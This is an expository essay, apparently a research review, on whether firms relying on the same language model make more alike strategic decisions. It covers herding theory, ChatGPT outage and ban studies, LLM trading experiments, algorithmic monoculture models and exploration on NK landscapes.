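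It is also hard to know which firms use the same model. Chatterji and colleagues' records leave out personal accounts, other AI systems and tools that companies built themselves. As more rivals use at least one model in common, few pairs without a shared model remain, so researchers may have to compare heavy use with light use.

AI projects would be a poor test of whether language models make companies' decisions more alike. Rivals may all invest in AI because of general enthusiasm for it or because the language models they consult overrate it, and both explanations predict the same investments. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* reports that the share of listed firms speaking positively about AI on earnings calls rose from near zero in 2016 to almost 25% by the third quarter of 2025. Store openings and product launches would be more useful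 to study, since they are frequent and less tied to the AI boom. Researchers should record the market position as well as the broad type of each decision.

A sharper test would be to repeat the trendslop experiment, with more specific choices, on each version of a model. If an update made a model recommend franchises over company-owned shops, the firms that use it should begin to shift towards franchises, and other firms should not. An economic shock is unlikely to cause the same shift at the same time and only among that model's users.

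*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) similarly treats price cuts and improvements in leading models as outside shocks. It finds that firms changed their behaviour in response, apparently using AI to target rivals more easily. Improvements in the models had a larger effect than price cuts.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy until 28 April. The ban surprised the markets and had nothing to do with how useful Italian firms found ChatGPT, so it is closer to a random experiment than firms' own decisions to adopt a model are.

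Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, used Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT to study share prices. They measured a firm's exposure by how well ChatGPT could do or improve the tasks in its line of business, and compared Italian firms with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, more exposed Italian firms lost about 9% of their value relative to less exposed ones, and smaller and newer firms were hit harder. Share prices did not notably rebound in the two months after the service returned, so investors may have worried more about future regulation than about the temporary loss of ChatGPT.

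A fall in share prices doesn't show whether Italian firms' decisions became less alike when they lost access. Researchers could test this by comparing Italian rivals with foreign ones, but the four-week block was too short for most strategic decisions. Few executives can have relied on ChatGPT for strategy only four months after its release. Some users also evaded the block with a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Bertomeu and colleagues cite research in which programmers' output recovered within days, though they argue that staff at listed companies were less free to use VPNs.

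Financial analysts' forecasts may be a better subject because they are frequent and numerical. Bertomeu and colleagues found that analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same firms. If the Italian analysts' forecasts also diverged, that would suggest ChatGPT had been making them more similar. But with fewer forecasts to compare, researchers could detect only a large change.

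## Why would managers follow the same advice as their rivals?

Managers who follow the same advice as their rivals may be acting sensibly. The advice may be better than their own judgement, and a failure is easier to excuse when the whole industry shares it. Economists and sociologists described four reasons for firms to act alike long before language models existed. A shared model adds a fifth, because it can lead firms to the same choice even when none of them knows what the others chose.

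### Copying earlier choices

Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) showed how people who reason well can ignore what they know. In an information cascade, each person sees what earlier people chose but not the evidence behind it. After a few choices, that record outweighs any one person's private knowledge.

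Suppose grocers decide one after another whether to open small city-centre shops. Each has private research that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and follows that research if the evidence is evenly balanced. The first two grocers' research favours the shops, so they open them. The third grocer's research is against the idea, but the first two decisions give it two pieces of evidence in favour, so it opens shops too. The fourth learns nothing from the third, which would have opened shops whatever its research showed. The fourth and every later grocer therefore have the same two pieces of evidence from earlier decisions, and they also open shops whatever their own research shows.

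If the first two grocers disagree, their choices cancel out and the third starts afresh. A cascade therefore begins with the first pair that agrees. Both members of a pair are right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so the chance that a cascade is wrong is

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5%

A grocer that joins a cascade is wrong about half as often as one that relies on its own research. But the hundredth grocer does no better than the third, because the choices made after the first agreeing pair reveal nothing about anyone's research. The theory predicts that firms converge one at a time, once they can see their rivals' choices. It also predicts that the convergence is fragile, because it depends on only two pieces of research. Sales figures from the first few shops could reverse it.

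### Failing in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) proposed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers copy one another to protect their reputations. They assumed that skilled managers tend to reach the same correct conclusions while unskilled ones make unrelated mistakes, so agreeing with a rival is a sign of skill.

Suppose a board thinks each of two rival managers has an even chance of being skilled. Skilled managers read the same evidence, which is right 70% of the time. Unskilled managers guess and are right half the time. If the board assumes that both managers used their own judgement, it can use the results and Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that the first manager is skilled.

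| | The rival succeeds | The rival fails |
|---|---|---|
| The manager succeeds | 64% | 47% |
| The manager fails | 20% | 53% |

With these numbers, a manager who fails along with a rival looks better than one who succeeds alone. A manager who privately doubts a rival's plan therefore loses standing by doing something else, even if the doubts prove right. Copying the plan avoids that loss. If the board realises that the manager copied, it learns nothing about the manager's skill from the result and keeps its estimate at 50%.

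This mechanism should be strongest among managers whose boards compare them with their peers, and weak among owners who answer to nobody. If two managers asked the same model, their agreement is no longer a sign of skill, but a board can only take that into account if it knows how they reached their decisions.

### Matching rivals and looking respectable

Some firms gain directly from acting alike. For example, a supplier may start city-centre deliveries only if several grocers open there. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that people in this position give a public forecast more weight than its accuracy justifies, because it also helps them predict what others will do. In their model, each person chooses

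choice = [αy + (1 − r)βx] / [α + (1 − r)β]

Here y is the public forecast, x is the person's private estimate, α and β are their respective precisions, and r is how much the person cares about matching others. Suppose the public forecast for growth in lunchtime sales is 10%, a grocer's private estimate is 4%, and the two are equally precise. The best estimate is 7%. If r is 0.5, the grocer plans for 8%, and so do other grocers with similar private estimates.

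Each firm gets its own version of a language model's answer and cannot see what its rivals received, so the answer is not fully public. But the more managers assume that their rivals use the same model, the more its answer works like a public forecast. Convergence should therefore depend on what managers believe about their rivals' advisers, and should weaken where firms gain from being different.

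The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* that organisations grow alike because of pressure from regulators and other powerful bodies, shared professional training, and imitation. None of these requires managers to calculate which strategy is best. When goals are unclear and nobody is sure what works, managers copy organisations that seem successful or legitimate. Copying reassures banks, regulators and recruits that the firm is properly run, so the theory predicts that firms will adopt similar respectable structures and vocabulary even where results do not improve.

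Language models tend to recommend fashionable strategies, so they may spread the same ideas of good management across firms. A manager could then adopt an industry's conventions without choosing a particular firm to imitate. Firms may also consult AI because other firms do and they want to look modern.

### Acting alike without seeing one another

The mechanisms differ in what managers have to see, so researchers could tell them apart.

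| | What managers have to see | Strongest when | Weaker when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | Rivals' earlier choices | Choices are visible but reasons are not | New public evidence arrives |
| Reputation | Rivals' choices, or a good guess at them | Boards compare managers with peers | Managers own the firm |
| Public signal | The same forecast | Firms gain from matching | Firms gain from differing |
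| Legitimacy | Respected organisations | Nobody is sure what works | Results are easy to measure |
| Shared model | Only the model's answer | Firms ask similar questions | Firms supply different information |

Cascades of imitation take time to build, but a shared model could lead 11 firms to the same plan in one week, while all the plans are still secret. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) similarly distinguishes between investors' imitation of one another and their common exposure to one technology.

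A simulated market shows how strong the second effect can be. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) had 15 AI agents with different goals and holdings react to news that a company was issuing shares. In the three rounds that began with the announcement, the agents placed only buy orders when all 15 ran on Mistral 7B and only sell orders when all 15 ran on Qwen 2.5 7B. Imitation is an unlikely explanation, because the agents could not see one another's identities or reasoning, and the experiment's design kept the latest price they saw almost constant. Both models are small, and larger ones may react less uniformly.

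Mixing models helped in that case. With five agents from each of three model families, all the orders went the same way in only 4 of 30 runs. But one model can still place far more than its share of the orders. When Li and Bandyopadhyay added explanatory text to an announcement of layoffs, Mistral's share of the orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, although it still ran only a third of the agents. Similarly, firms in an industry may consult three models but act mainly on the advice of the one that recommends doing something.

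### Eleven managers and one model

Each manager may do better by following the model even though the group loses information. Suppose 11 managers must judge whether office workers will return to city centres. Each is right 70% of the time, a model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When a manager and the model disagree, the model is right 63% of the time (0.24 out of 0.38). So even a manager who firmly disagrees with the model is more likely to be right by following it.

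The table shows what happens as more managers follow the model and the rest keep to their own judgement.

| Managers who follow the model | Average number who are right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 | 92% |
| 1 | 7.8 | 93% |
| 3 | 8.0 | 90% |
| 5 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 11 | 8.8 | 80% |

Each additional manager who follows the model raises the average. The first also makes the majority slightly more reliable, because one of the 11 votes is now better than the rest. After that, the majority becomes less reliable, and most of the decline occurs by the time five managers follow the model.

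The firms may not notice any loss, because on average more of them are right when they follow the model, at least before counting the effects of competition between them. The loss falls on anyone who treats the industry's majority view as evidence, such as a bank, a supplier or a twelfth grocer. The firms' bets also become correlated. If everyone follows the model, all 11 managers are wrong 20% of the time, compared with less than once in 500,000 times if they judge independently.

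The best method would combine the managers' judgements with the model's advice. If the managers first wrote down their own judgements and then pooled them, giving the model the weight of about 1.6 managers, the group would be right 94% of the time. A single company can do this with its own staff, but rivals seldom share their private views, and competition law limits how much they may share.

A shared model can also make a cascade more misleading. Suppose a twelfth grocer sees two rivals open shops and believes that each relied on separate advice that is right 80% of the time. Its own research, which is right 70% of the time, suggests that opening is a mistake. The grocer would calculate an 87% chance that its rivals are right. If both rivals had followed the same model, the correct figure would be 63%. The grocer would open a shop in either case, but at 87% it will commit more money and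 need more contrary evidence to change its mind.

### Does "the model recommended it" protect a manager?

Managers have more reason to follow a model's advice if doing so also protects them from blame when a decision fails. The experimental evidence, which comes from outside business strategy, suggests that AI advice can reduce blame in some circumstances.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a hypothetical doctor whose patient was harmed. An AI system had recommended either a standard or an unusual drug dose, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants were more lenient towards doctors who followed it. When it had recommended the unusual dose, participants were not similarly lenient towards doctors who rejected it and gave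 the standard one. The AI's endorsement may therefore have made an unusual treatment easier to defend.

A chief executive's safest choice would be a conventional plan that the model also recommends. Rejecting that plan and then failing looks worst, since the executive has gone against both the industry and the model. Boards may judge differently from the public, because they can ask what information the executive gave the model and why nobody checked the answer.

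Managers may be better protected from blame if they hand over a decision entirely than if they only take advice. In a laboratory experiment, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found that people avoided punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than to another person. Most executives take advice from models but still make the decision themselves, so this result applies better to routine operations that firms have automated.

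Neither experiment tested whether people are more forgiving when rivals made the same mistake. Researchers could ask company directors to judge a failed acquisition, and vary whether a model had recommended it and whether competitors had made similar purchases. If each factor reduced blame separately, managers who followed the same model as their rivals would have two excuses for a failure.

### Do AI investors copy one another?

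The closest evidence on copying comes from investors, whose decisions are frequent and easy to record. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) repeated an earlier herding experiment, replacing the human finance professionals with language models.

Traders in the experiment buy or sell an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees what earlier traders did and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. In the version that gives traders a reason to herd, the price reacts too slowly to their orders, so past trades contain information that the price does not yet reflect. The human professionals traded on their own signals in 51% of decisions, and four language models did so in 97%. Humans followed the crowd against their own signals in about 6% of decisions, and the models never did.

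The models acted independently partly by mistake. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received a bad signal, calculated that the asset was worth 30, and decided to sell. Its calculation left out the earlier trades, which raised the correct value to 83. When Hansen and Lee told the models how to maximise profit, herding rose to 47% of decisions and average expected profit roughly quadrupled. How much a model copies rivals may therefore depend on the prompt.

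The result is reassuring about imitation but not about a shared adviser, because the experiment gave each trader a separate signal, and firms may lose that separation when they all ask one model. Three of the four models followed their signals every time in this version. If those signals had all come from the same source, the traders would all have placed the same order. Song reports in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* that agents do herd when they look up overlapping information.

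In other experiments, reported in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI agents expected recent price movements to continue, as many people do. But they acted on their expectations much more consistently than small investors, whose trades often have little to do with their stated beliefs. Traders who share a belief are therefore more likely to make the same trades when AI agents place their orders.

Acting on a shared belief can also be useful. In simulations by Ross and colleagues, prices came closer to an asset's true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Random trading is an easy standard to beat, but the simulations show that correlated trades don't always push prices in the wrong direction.

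### Real investors and ChatGPT

A study by He uses 21 unexpected ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 to see what happens when real investors lose access to a shared adviser. It compares trading in 2,340 American stocks during each outage with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Trades by private individuals fell by about 6%, which suggests that some of these investors had been using ChatGPT.

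Shares also moved together less during outages. Principal component analysis finds the single pattern that explains the most variation in a group of price movements. Within industries, that pattern explained 14% of the variation during outages and 21% at other times. Across the market, the figures were 11% and 17%. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5%, more than twice the fall in company-specific volatility.

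These results fit the idea that ChatGPT aligns investors, but the study infers disagreement from trading volume and has no record of what anyone asked or which investors used the service. Outages also did not significantly change how far private investors' orders leaned towards buying or selling, although the balance of orders became more volatile. On the other hand, if some investors switched to another chatbot during outages, the measured effect would be too small.

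It is also unclear whether ChatGPT spread errors or useful information, since both can make shares move together. He argues that it spread errors, because when ChatGPT was available, selling by private investors was followed by further price falls and then a reversal. However, none of the differences in the main test of selling were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An earlier study of eight outages in 2023 was more favourable. According to SMU, the Singapore university where three researchers did the study, it found that professional investors also use ChatGPT and that access to it helps share prices reflect information in the long run.

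Both effects may occur, but in different places. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares two websites where investors discuss shares. Seeking Alpha pays its writers and has editors who review every article, whereas anyone can post on Reddit's WallStreetBets without review. On Seeking Alpha, the tone of readers' comments varied about 10% less after AI-written articles, and the optimism or pessimism of those articles predicted returns that did not later reverse. On WallStreetBets, AI-written posts did not significantly reduce disagreement, but commenters tended to adopt the tone of the post, and volatile trading followed. A firm whose staff check a model's claims before the board sees them is more like Seeking Alpha than WallStreetBets.

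*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) follows 3,505 cryptocurrency trading agents that all ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B, and traded real money in 12 tokens for 21 days. Each agent's user chose its settings and wrote its strategy. The paper treats these instructions and the trading software as its experimental variables, because they are what differs between agents in practice. Researchers could use records of this kind of trading to measure how much variety users' instructions preserve when the model is the same.

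### How far do investors resemble executives?

Investors and executives both make uncertain choices from largely public information, and they can consult the same models. But an investor can reverse a trade in minutes, and a grocer can't get out of ten-year leases that quickly. Most private investors also risk their own money and answer to no board, so we can learn little from them about how reputation and blame affect managers.

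Another difference is that stock prices discourage herding, because each purchase raises the price and makes the next one less attractive. In the experiment with human professionals, following the crowd was never the profitable choice when the price adjusted fully to each trade. A grocer that copies its rivals may pay higher rents, but none of its costs adjust as quickly or completely as a share price. Cascades may therefore form more easily among executives than among investors.

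Professional fund managers are a closer match, because their employers compare them with their peers. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) measured how similar the share portfolios of large American investment managers were between 2013 and 2022. During the COVID-19 crisis in mid-2020, average similarity was about a third higher than in the surrounding non-crisis years. The paper attributes part of such herding to AI, but ChatGPT did not exist in 2020, so professionals' portfolios can evidently become more similar in a crisis without a shared chatbot.

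## Can a more accurate adviser leave an industry worse off?

In theory, a more accurate adviser can leave an industry worse off. Two competing firms can each do better by using a more accurate shared adviser, whatever the other does, and still both end up worse off than if neither had used it. In typical worked examples, the loss is a few per cent or less and arises only when the adviser is moderately better than the firms' own judgement. The evidence comes from mathematics and simulations, mostly about hiring, where rivals compete for the same people much as they might compete for the same markets.

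### Two firms hiring from one list

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm knows these values, so each relies on an imperfect ranking. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a vendor's algorithm, which gives every customer the same ranking. The two staff rankings are equally accurate and err independently, while the algorithm is more accurate than either. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

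The firm that hires first should use the algorithm. The choice is harder for the firm that hires second. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up because the first has already hired the top candidate. If the second firm uses its own ranking, its top choice may still be available. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that has filled one post and can either appoint the runner-up or meet again the next day to re-rank the remaining candidates. They assume that a new ranking of equal accuracy gives a better second hire, on average, than appointing the runner-up. They also assume that the second firm does better if the first used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates remain.

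From these assumptions they prove that, however accurate the staff rankings are, some more accurate algorithm will make both firms worse off. If the algorithm is only as accurate as the staff, a firm whose rival uses it does better by relying on its own staff. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where that firm would earn the same either way. Both firms would then earn more if neither used the algorithm, because a rival relying on its staff takes the best people less often. If the algorithm improves slightly further, each firm does strictly better by using it, whatever the other does, but both still earn less than they would without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan liken this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

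The firms can lose without any crisis or sudden change in conditions, but the losses in the examples are small. With two firms and three candidates, the people hired with the algorithm were worth about 4% less in total than the people the staff would have chosen. With three firms and four candidates, each firm got 0.551 with the algorithm and would have got 0.552 without it.

The result also depends on how the errors in the rankings are distributed. It holds for three candidates when the errors follow a bell curve. With 15 candidates and a distribution that produces more extreme errors, a firm can do better using the same ranking as its rival than using a separate, equally accurate one. In another standard model of ranking, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

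### From candidates to projects

Two firms that agree on the best candidate still hire different people, because a candidate can take only one job. But several firms can enter the same market. Two grocers that favour the same district can both open there and divide the customers, while a better district goes without a shop.

Suppose two firms each pick one of two projects, exactly one of which is good. The good project pays 1, which the firms split if both pick it. Each firm's own judgement is right 70% of the time, independently of the other's, and a language model is right 85% of the time. If both firms rely on their own judgement, each earns 0.7 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.455 on average. The other cases are calculated the same way.

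| Firm A relies on | Firm B relies on | A earns | B earns | Chance that someone picks the good project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | Itself | 0.455 | 0.455 | 91% |
| The model | Itself | 0.553 | 0.403 | 95.5% |
| The model | The model | 0.425 | 0.425 | 85% |

If its rival does not use the model, a firm raises its earnings from 0.455 to 0.553 by using it. If the rival does use the model, the firm raises its earnings from 0.403 to 0.425 by using it too. Both firms therefore use the model and earn 0.425 each, less than the 0.455 each would earn if neither used it. The industry's total earnings are highest when only one firm uses the model, but the other firm can then earn more by adopting it.

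As in the example of the 11 managers, the firms may not notice the loss, because each is right more often with the model than without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a similar warning about shared algorithms.

Let h be the accuracy of each firm's own judgement and a the accuracy of the model. The trap exists when

2h/(1 + h) < a < 1 − (1 − h)²

If each firm is right 70% of the time on its own (h = 0.7), both will use the model even though this leaves the industry worse off when the model's accuracy is between about 82% and 91%. Below 82%, a firm whose rival uses the model does better using its own judgement. Above 91%, two firms sharing the model find the good project more often than two firms judging independently, though they would find it more often still if only one of them used the model. If each firm is right 60% of the time, the range is 75% to 84%.

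A small improvement in the model's accuracy can suddenly leave the industry worse off. When the model is 82% accurate, one firm uses it, the other relies on its own judgment, and at least one of them picks the good project about 95% of the time. At 83% accuracy, both firms use the model, and the chance that at least one picks the good project drops to 83%.

The harm comes from sharing the model, not from its accuracy. If each firm had its own 85%-accurate model and the two models erred independently, at least one firm would pick the good project 98% of the time and each would earn 0.489. In the analysis by Cohen and colleagues, training each model on a separate sample of data makes the errors independent. Firms can't easily get the same result by buying from different developers, since commercial models often make the same mistakes.

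The result also depends on the assumption that the firms split the payoff equally. If a price war leaves each firm with less than about 41% of what it would earn alone, one of them does better by abandoning the shared model. If each keeps more than about 58%, perhaps because two shops attract more people to a district, both gain from sharing the model. Customers may prefer two competing shops to one, so a loss to the firms isn't always a loss to society.

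### Many firms and large errors

The advantage of independent judgement can be much greater in a large market. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) studies a market with many firms and more applicants than jobs. When firms judge independently, an applicant gets a job if at least one firm's estimate is high enough, so only the highest estimate of each applicant matters. If extreme errors are rare, many firms will together hire almost exactly the best applicants, even though each firm's own estimates are poor. When all the firms share one estimate, adding firms doesn't reduce the errors. Firms that judge independently can therefore hire better applicants overall than firms that share a much more accurate algorithm.

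Applicants, however, are better off on average with the shared algorithm. Anyone who qualifies at one firm qualifies at all of them and can take the job they like most. The number of people without jobs is the same either way because the number of jobs is fixed.

The advantage for firms disappears when huge errors are common. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, show that an applicant's best score then depends mainly on luck, so as the number of independent judges grows, the best applicants become no more likely to succeed than the worst. Business strategy may be closer to this case, since a bad project gets built if even one firm wildly overrates it. Whether independent firms would choose better projects than firms with a shared model therefore depends on how often they make such errors, which the theory can't determine.

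### Replies to the critics

Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of shared algorithms, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that some common objections fail and that the others are not decisive.

The most prominent objection to a shared hiring algorithm is that an applicant rejected by one firm will be rejected by all of them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the runner-up at one firm becomes the top candidate at the next, and that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without work. A shared algorithm might still shut out a whole social group by ranking its members last. But independent algorithms can also shut out a group, even if none of them ranks it last, because someone whom every firm ranks second may get no job. Which system is worse for the group depends on how biased the algorithms are.

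Another worry is that applicants lose the chance to improve and try elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good algorithm will account for new qualifications, and that wealthier people can often afford more applications. But a single algorithm might be easier to game, so they suggest averaging several algorithms into one. Fooling only one of them would then help an applicant less than real improvement would.

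They take the loss of accuracy more seriously and offer three replies. One is that people and firms also make correlated errors, because they share biases and information. In the two-project example, if the firms' own judgements had a correlation of about 0.29, at least one firm would pick the good project only 85% of the time without the model, and using the model would no longer leave the industry worse off.

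Hedden and Raghavan also reply that firms don't have to use the shared algorithm. If it overlooks good candidates, a firm can profit by finding new information and hiring them. The trap shows that this incentive sometimes fails, but they point out that the resulting gap was modest.

A shared algorithm could pool what all the firms know. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of everyone's estimates hired the best people. Firms with independent estimates did almost as well, and firms that shared one ordinary estimate did worst. Hedden and Raghavan admit that pooling may be impractical, since collecting every manager's opinion could defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

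Pooling also fails to solve the two-project problem. Even when both firms disagree with the model, the model is right 51% of the time, so the best pooled recommendation always matches the model's. Both firms would still pick the same project, and it would be the wrong one 15% of the time.

Hedden and Raghavan find one objection perhaps most compelling: a shared algorithm may stop people from trying uncertain options, a long-run harm that doesn't show up in a single round of decisions. They prove that when everyone picks whatever has worked best so far, several separate groups eventually identify the better of two options more often than one group that shares all its information. They add that real platforms deliberately run experiments, and that even a few users who ignore the recommendations can supply the missing information.

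### A limit on the loss

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2025) proves a limit on how bad the hiring problem can get. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) In any equilibrium, where no firm gains by changing its own choice of adviser, the firms together get at least half the value they would get under the best possible choice of advisers. This holds for any number of firms and advisers. Equivalently, the price of anarchy, which is the best possible total value divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, is at most 2.

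The proof compares the people hired under the best choice of advisers with those hired in the equilibrium. If at least half of the value under the best choice comes from people whom earlier firms would have taken in the equilibrium, the firms already have that half. Otherwise, more than half comes from people still available at each firm's turn. Each firm could hire someone at least as good, on average, by switching to the adviser it would use under the best choice. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms already earn at least half of the best total.

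Losses close to this limit are possible. For example, the applicants might include one excellent candidate, another who is nearly as good, and a vast number who would add nothing to a firm. One shared adviser always ranks the best candidate first but ranks everyone else at random. A second places both good candidates somewhere in its top n, where n is the number of firms, so both would be hired if every firm used it. But each firm prefers the adviser that identifies the best candidate, so the other good candidate almost certainly goes unhired.

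The paper calls monoculture "close to optimal", which is generous because the limit allows a loss of half the value. In the two-project example, the ratio is only about 1.12 (95.5% divided by 85%).

The proof also assumes that no candidate has a negative value, but a bad acquisition can lose money. When Kleinberg and Raghavan allowed negative values, they constructed cases in which the firms made a loss overall even though a profit was possible.

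A further assumption is that every adviser is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Kleinberg and colleagues relax this because advisers, including language models, can be biased. If the right order is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the limit becomes

1 + 1/(1 − δ)²

The limit is about 2.6 when δ is 0.2, and 5 when δ is 0.5. If the bias is unrestricted, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of firms. Language models tend to overrate AI, which could violate the original assumption if it leads a model to rank mediocre AI projects above better plans that don't involve AI.

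### What carries over to strategy

The reply about exclusion assumes a fixed number of jobs, so it applies poorly to grocers, because the number of towns that get one isn't fixed. If ten grocers each have an independent 40% chance of judging a town worth serving, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will open there. If all ten follow a single judgement with the same odds, the chance falls to 40%. Hedden and Raghavan concede a similar point about film awards, since every jury can honour the same actor. But they expect competition to limit such agreement, because viewers would have little reason to watch identical ceremonies.

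*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) models firms that see the same score for every applicant. In one version, an applicant who has a chance s of passing interviews and attracts n firms is worth s/n to each of them, the same sharing rule as in the two-project example. Firms that simply pursue the highest scores end up pursuing the same people. Firms that allow for their rivals spread out, and may even skip the second-best tenth of applicants to interview the third-best tenth. When there are many firms and each can interview only a few people, spreading out in this way produces almost as many hires as a central planner could.

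The firms in the two-project example choose the same project because half of an 85% chance is worth more than all of a 15% chance. If two districts instead had separate chances of success of 85% and 60%, two grocers in the better one would earn 0.425 each on average, and either could earn 0.60 by moving. A shared model therefore causes less crowding when its second choice is nearly as good as its first and firms take their rivals into account.

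To do that, they need to know how many rivals are considering the same option. Baek and colleagues find that a firm may need hundreds of observations to work this out from its own records, even when it has only two groups of applicants to choose between. A grocer that enters only a few new markets in a decade would have far fewer. Baek and colleagues recommend that hiring platforms tell firms how much competition each applicant attracts. A language-model developer could in principle tell clients how often it has recommended the same district to others, but that could expose rivals' plans.

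Prices also respond when firms crowd together. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings react to the choices of AI agents. The agents agreed extremely closely on the first day, but whether their agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions rather than on which AI models they used. A model of a single round of decisions can therefore show how crowding starts but not how long it will last.

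All the hiring models above also assume that a given candidate is worth the same to every firm. The value of a market or project, however, varies by firm. A grocer with its own bakery, for example, can make money in a district where a discount chain would fail. Peng and Garg suggest that a shared algorithm may do more harm when firms want different things, because it gives less weight to how well an applicant suits each firm. A language model that has little information about the firms it advises could do the same kind of harm by recommending that both grocers enter the district that best suits an average grocer.

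## What does an industry lose when its firms search alike?

An industry whose firms search alike may improve quickly at first, then settle on a worse way of doing business than it could have found. If every grocer follows the same advice, nobody tries the alternatives or learns which would have worked. This loss can build up over years, unlike the crowding in the two-project example. The evidence comes from theory and simulation. No published study appears to have tracked an industry's discoveries before and after its firms began using the same language models.

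*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) describes the choice between exploration, which means trying uncertain new options, and exploitation, which means refining options already known to work. Exploitation usually brings returns sooner and more reliably, so organisations that learn from their results tend to explore too little. March simulated an organisation whose members adopted beliefs from a shared code, while the code changed to match members whose beliefs were more accurate. Organisations whose members adopted the code slowly ended up with more accurate beliefs, because members who adopted it quickly soon agreed with it and could no longer improve it.

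A language model learns from text about what many firms have tried. If its advice makes firms more alike, later models will have less varied experience to learn from.

### A grocer on a local peak

Researchers often study this question with an NK landscape, a simulated problem with N yes-or-no decisions in which the value of each depends on K others. Levinthal (1997) applied it to organisations in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*.

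A landscape with N = 3 and K = 1 is small enough to work through by hand. A grocer decides whether to replace large suburban stores with small city-centre shops, weekly groceries with ready-made lunches, and weekly deliveries with daily ones. The value of the small shops depends on whether they sell lunches, the value of the lunches depends on whether deliveries are daily, and the value of daily deliveries depends on whether the shops are too small to store much. Each decision scores 6 if the grocer changes neither it nor the decision it depends on, 9 if the grocer changes both, and 3 if the grocer changes only one. The plan's score is the average of the three scores.

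| Changes made | Number of such plans | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | (6 + 6 + 6) / 3 | 6 |
| One | 3 | (6 + 3 + 3) / 3 | 4 |
| Two | 3 | (9 + 3 + 3) / 3 | 5 |
| All three | 1 | (9 + 9 + 9) / 3 | 9 |

A grocer's old plan scores 6, and any single change lowers the score to 4. The old plan is therefore a local peak, meaning that no single change can improve it. A grocer that starts with this plan, tests one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never reach the plan that scores 9. If K were zero, the effect of each change would not depend on the others, and testing one change at a time would always lead to the best plan. A larger K usually creates more local peaks.

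A firm's starting point therefore matters. Suppose each grocer repeatedly makes whichever single change raises its score most. Grocers that start with zero or one change end at 6, and those that start with two or three end at 9, so four of the eight plans lead to each peak. If ten grocers start from independent random plans, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one reaches 9 (1 − 0.5¹⁰), and the others can then copy it. If a model gives all ten the same random starting plan, the chance that any reaches 9 is 50%.

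### Early gains and later losses

Copying too early can prevent that discovery. Suppose one grocer still has the old plan, which scores 6, and a rival has made two of the three changes and scores 5. If the rival copies the old plan, it gains a point immediately, but both grocers are then stuck at 6. If it keeps experimenting, it can make the last change and reach 9, and the other grocer can then copy the better plan.

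In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, Lazer and Friedman (2007) found that simulated groups that shared solutions quickly did better early on but worse in the long run.

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) reproduced that result in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* and added an AI adviser. They simulated 100 research teams, each making 20 yes-or-no decisions, ten of which the AI could advise on. In the main version, a team had a 10% chance each round of looking to its most successful neighbour and copying it if that would help. Otherwise, it either tested one change within its own expertise or asked the AI. The AI recommended the best-performing team's current choices on those ten decisions, and the team accepted the advice only if it improved its results.

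The outcome depended on how independent the AI's ten decisions were of the other ten. With K = 9, the value of each decision depends on itself and nine others. When at least eight of those ten, on average, were in the same half of the problem, light or moderate use of the AI improved the teams' final results. When seven or fewer were, the AI helped little at best, and heavy use made results worse. A uniform recommendation about prices, for example, might work well if the right prices hardly depend on a firm's suppliers and staff.

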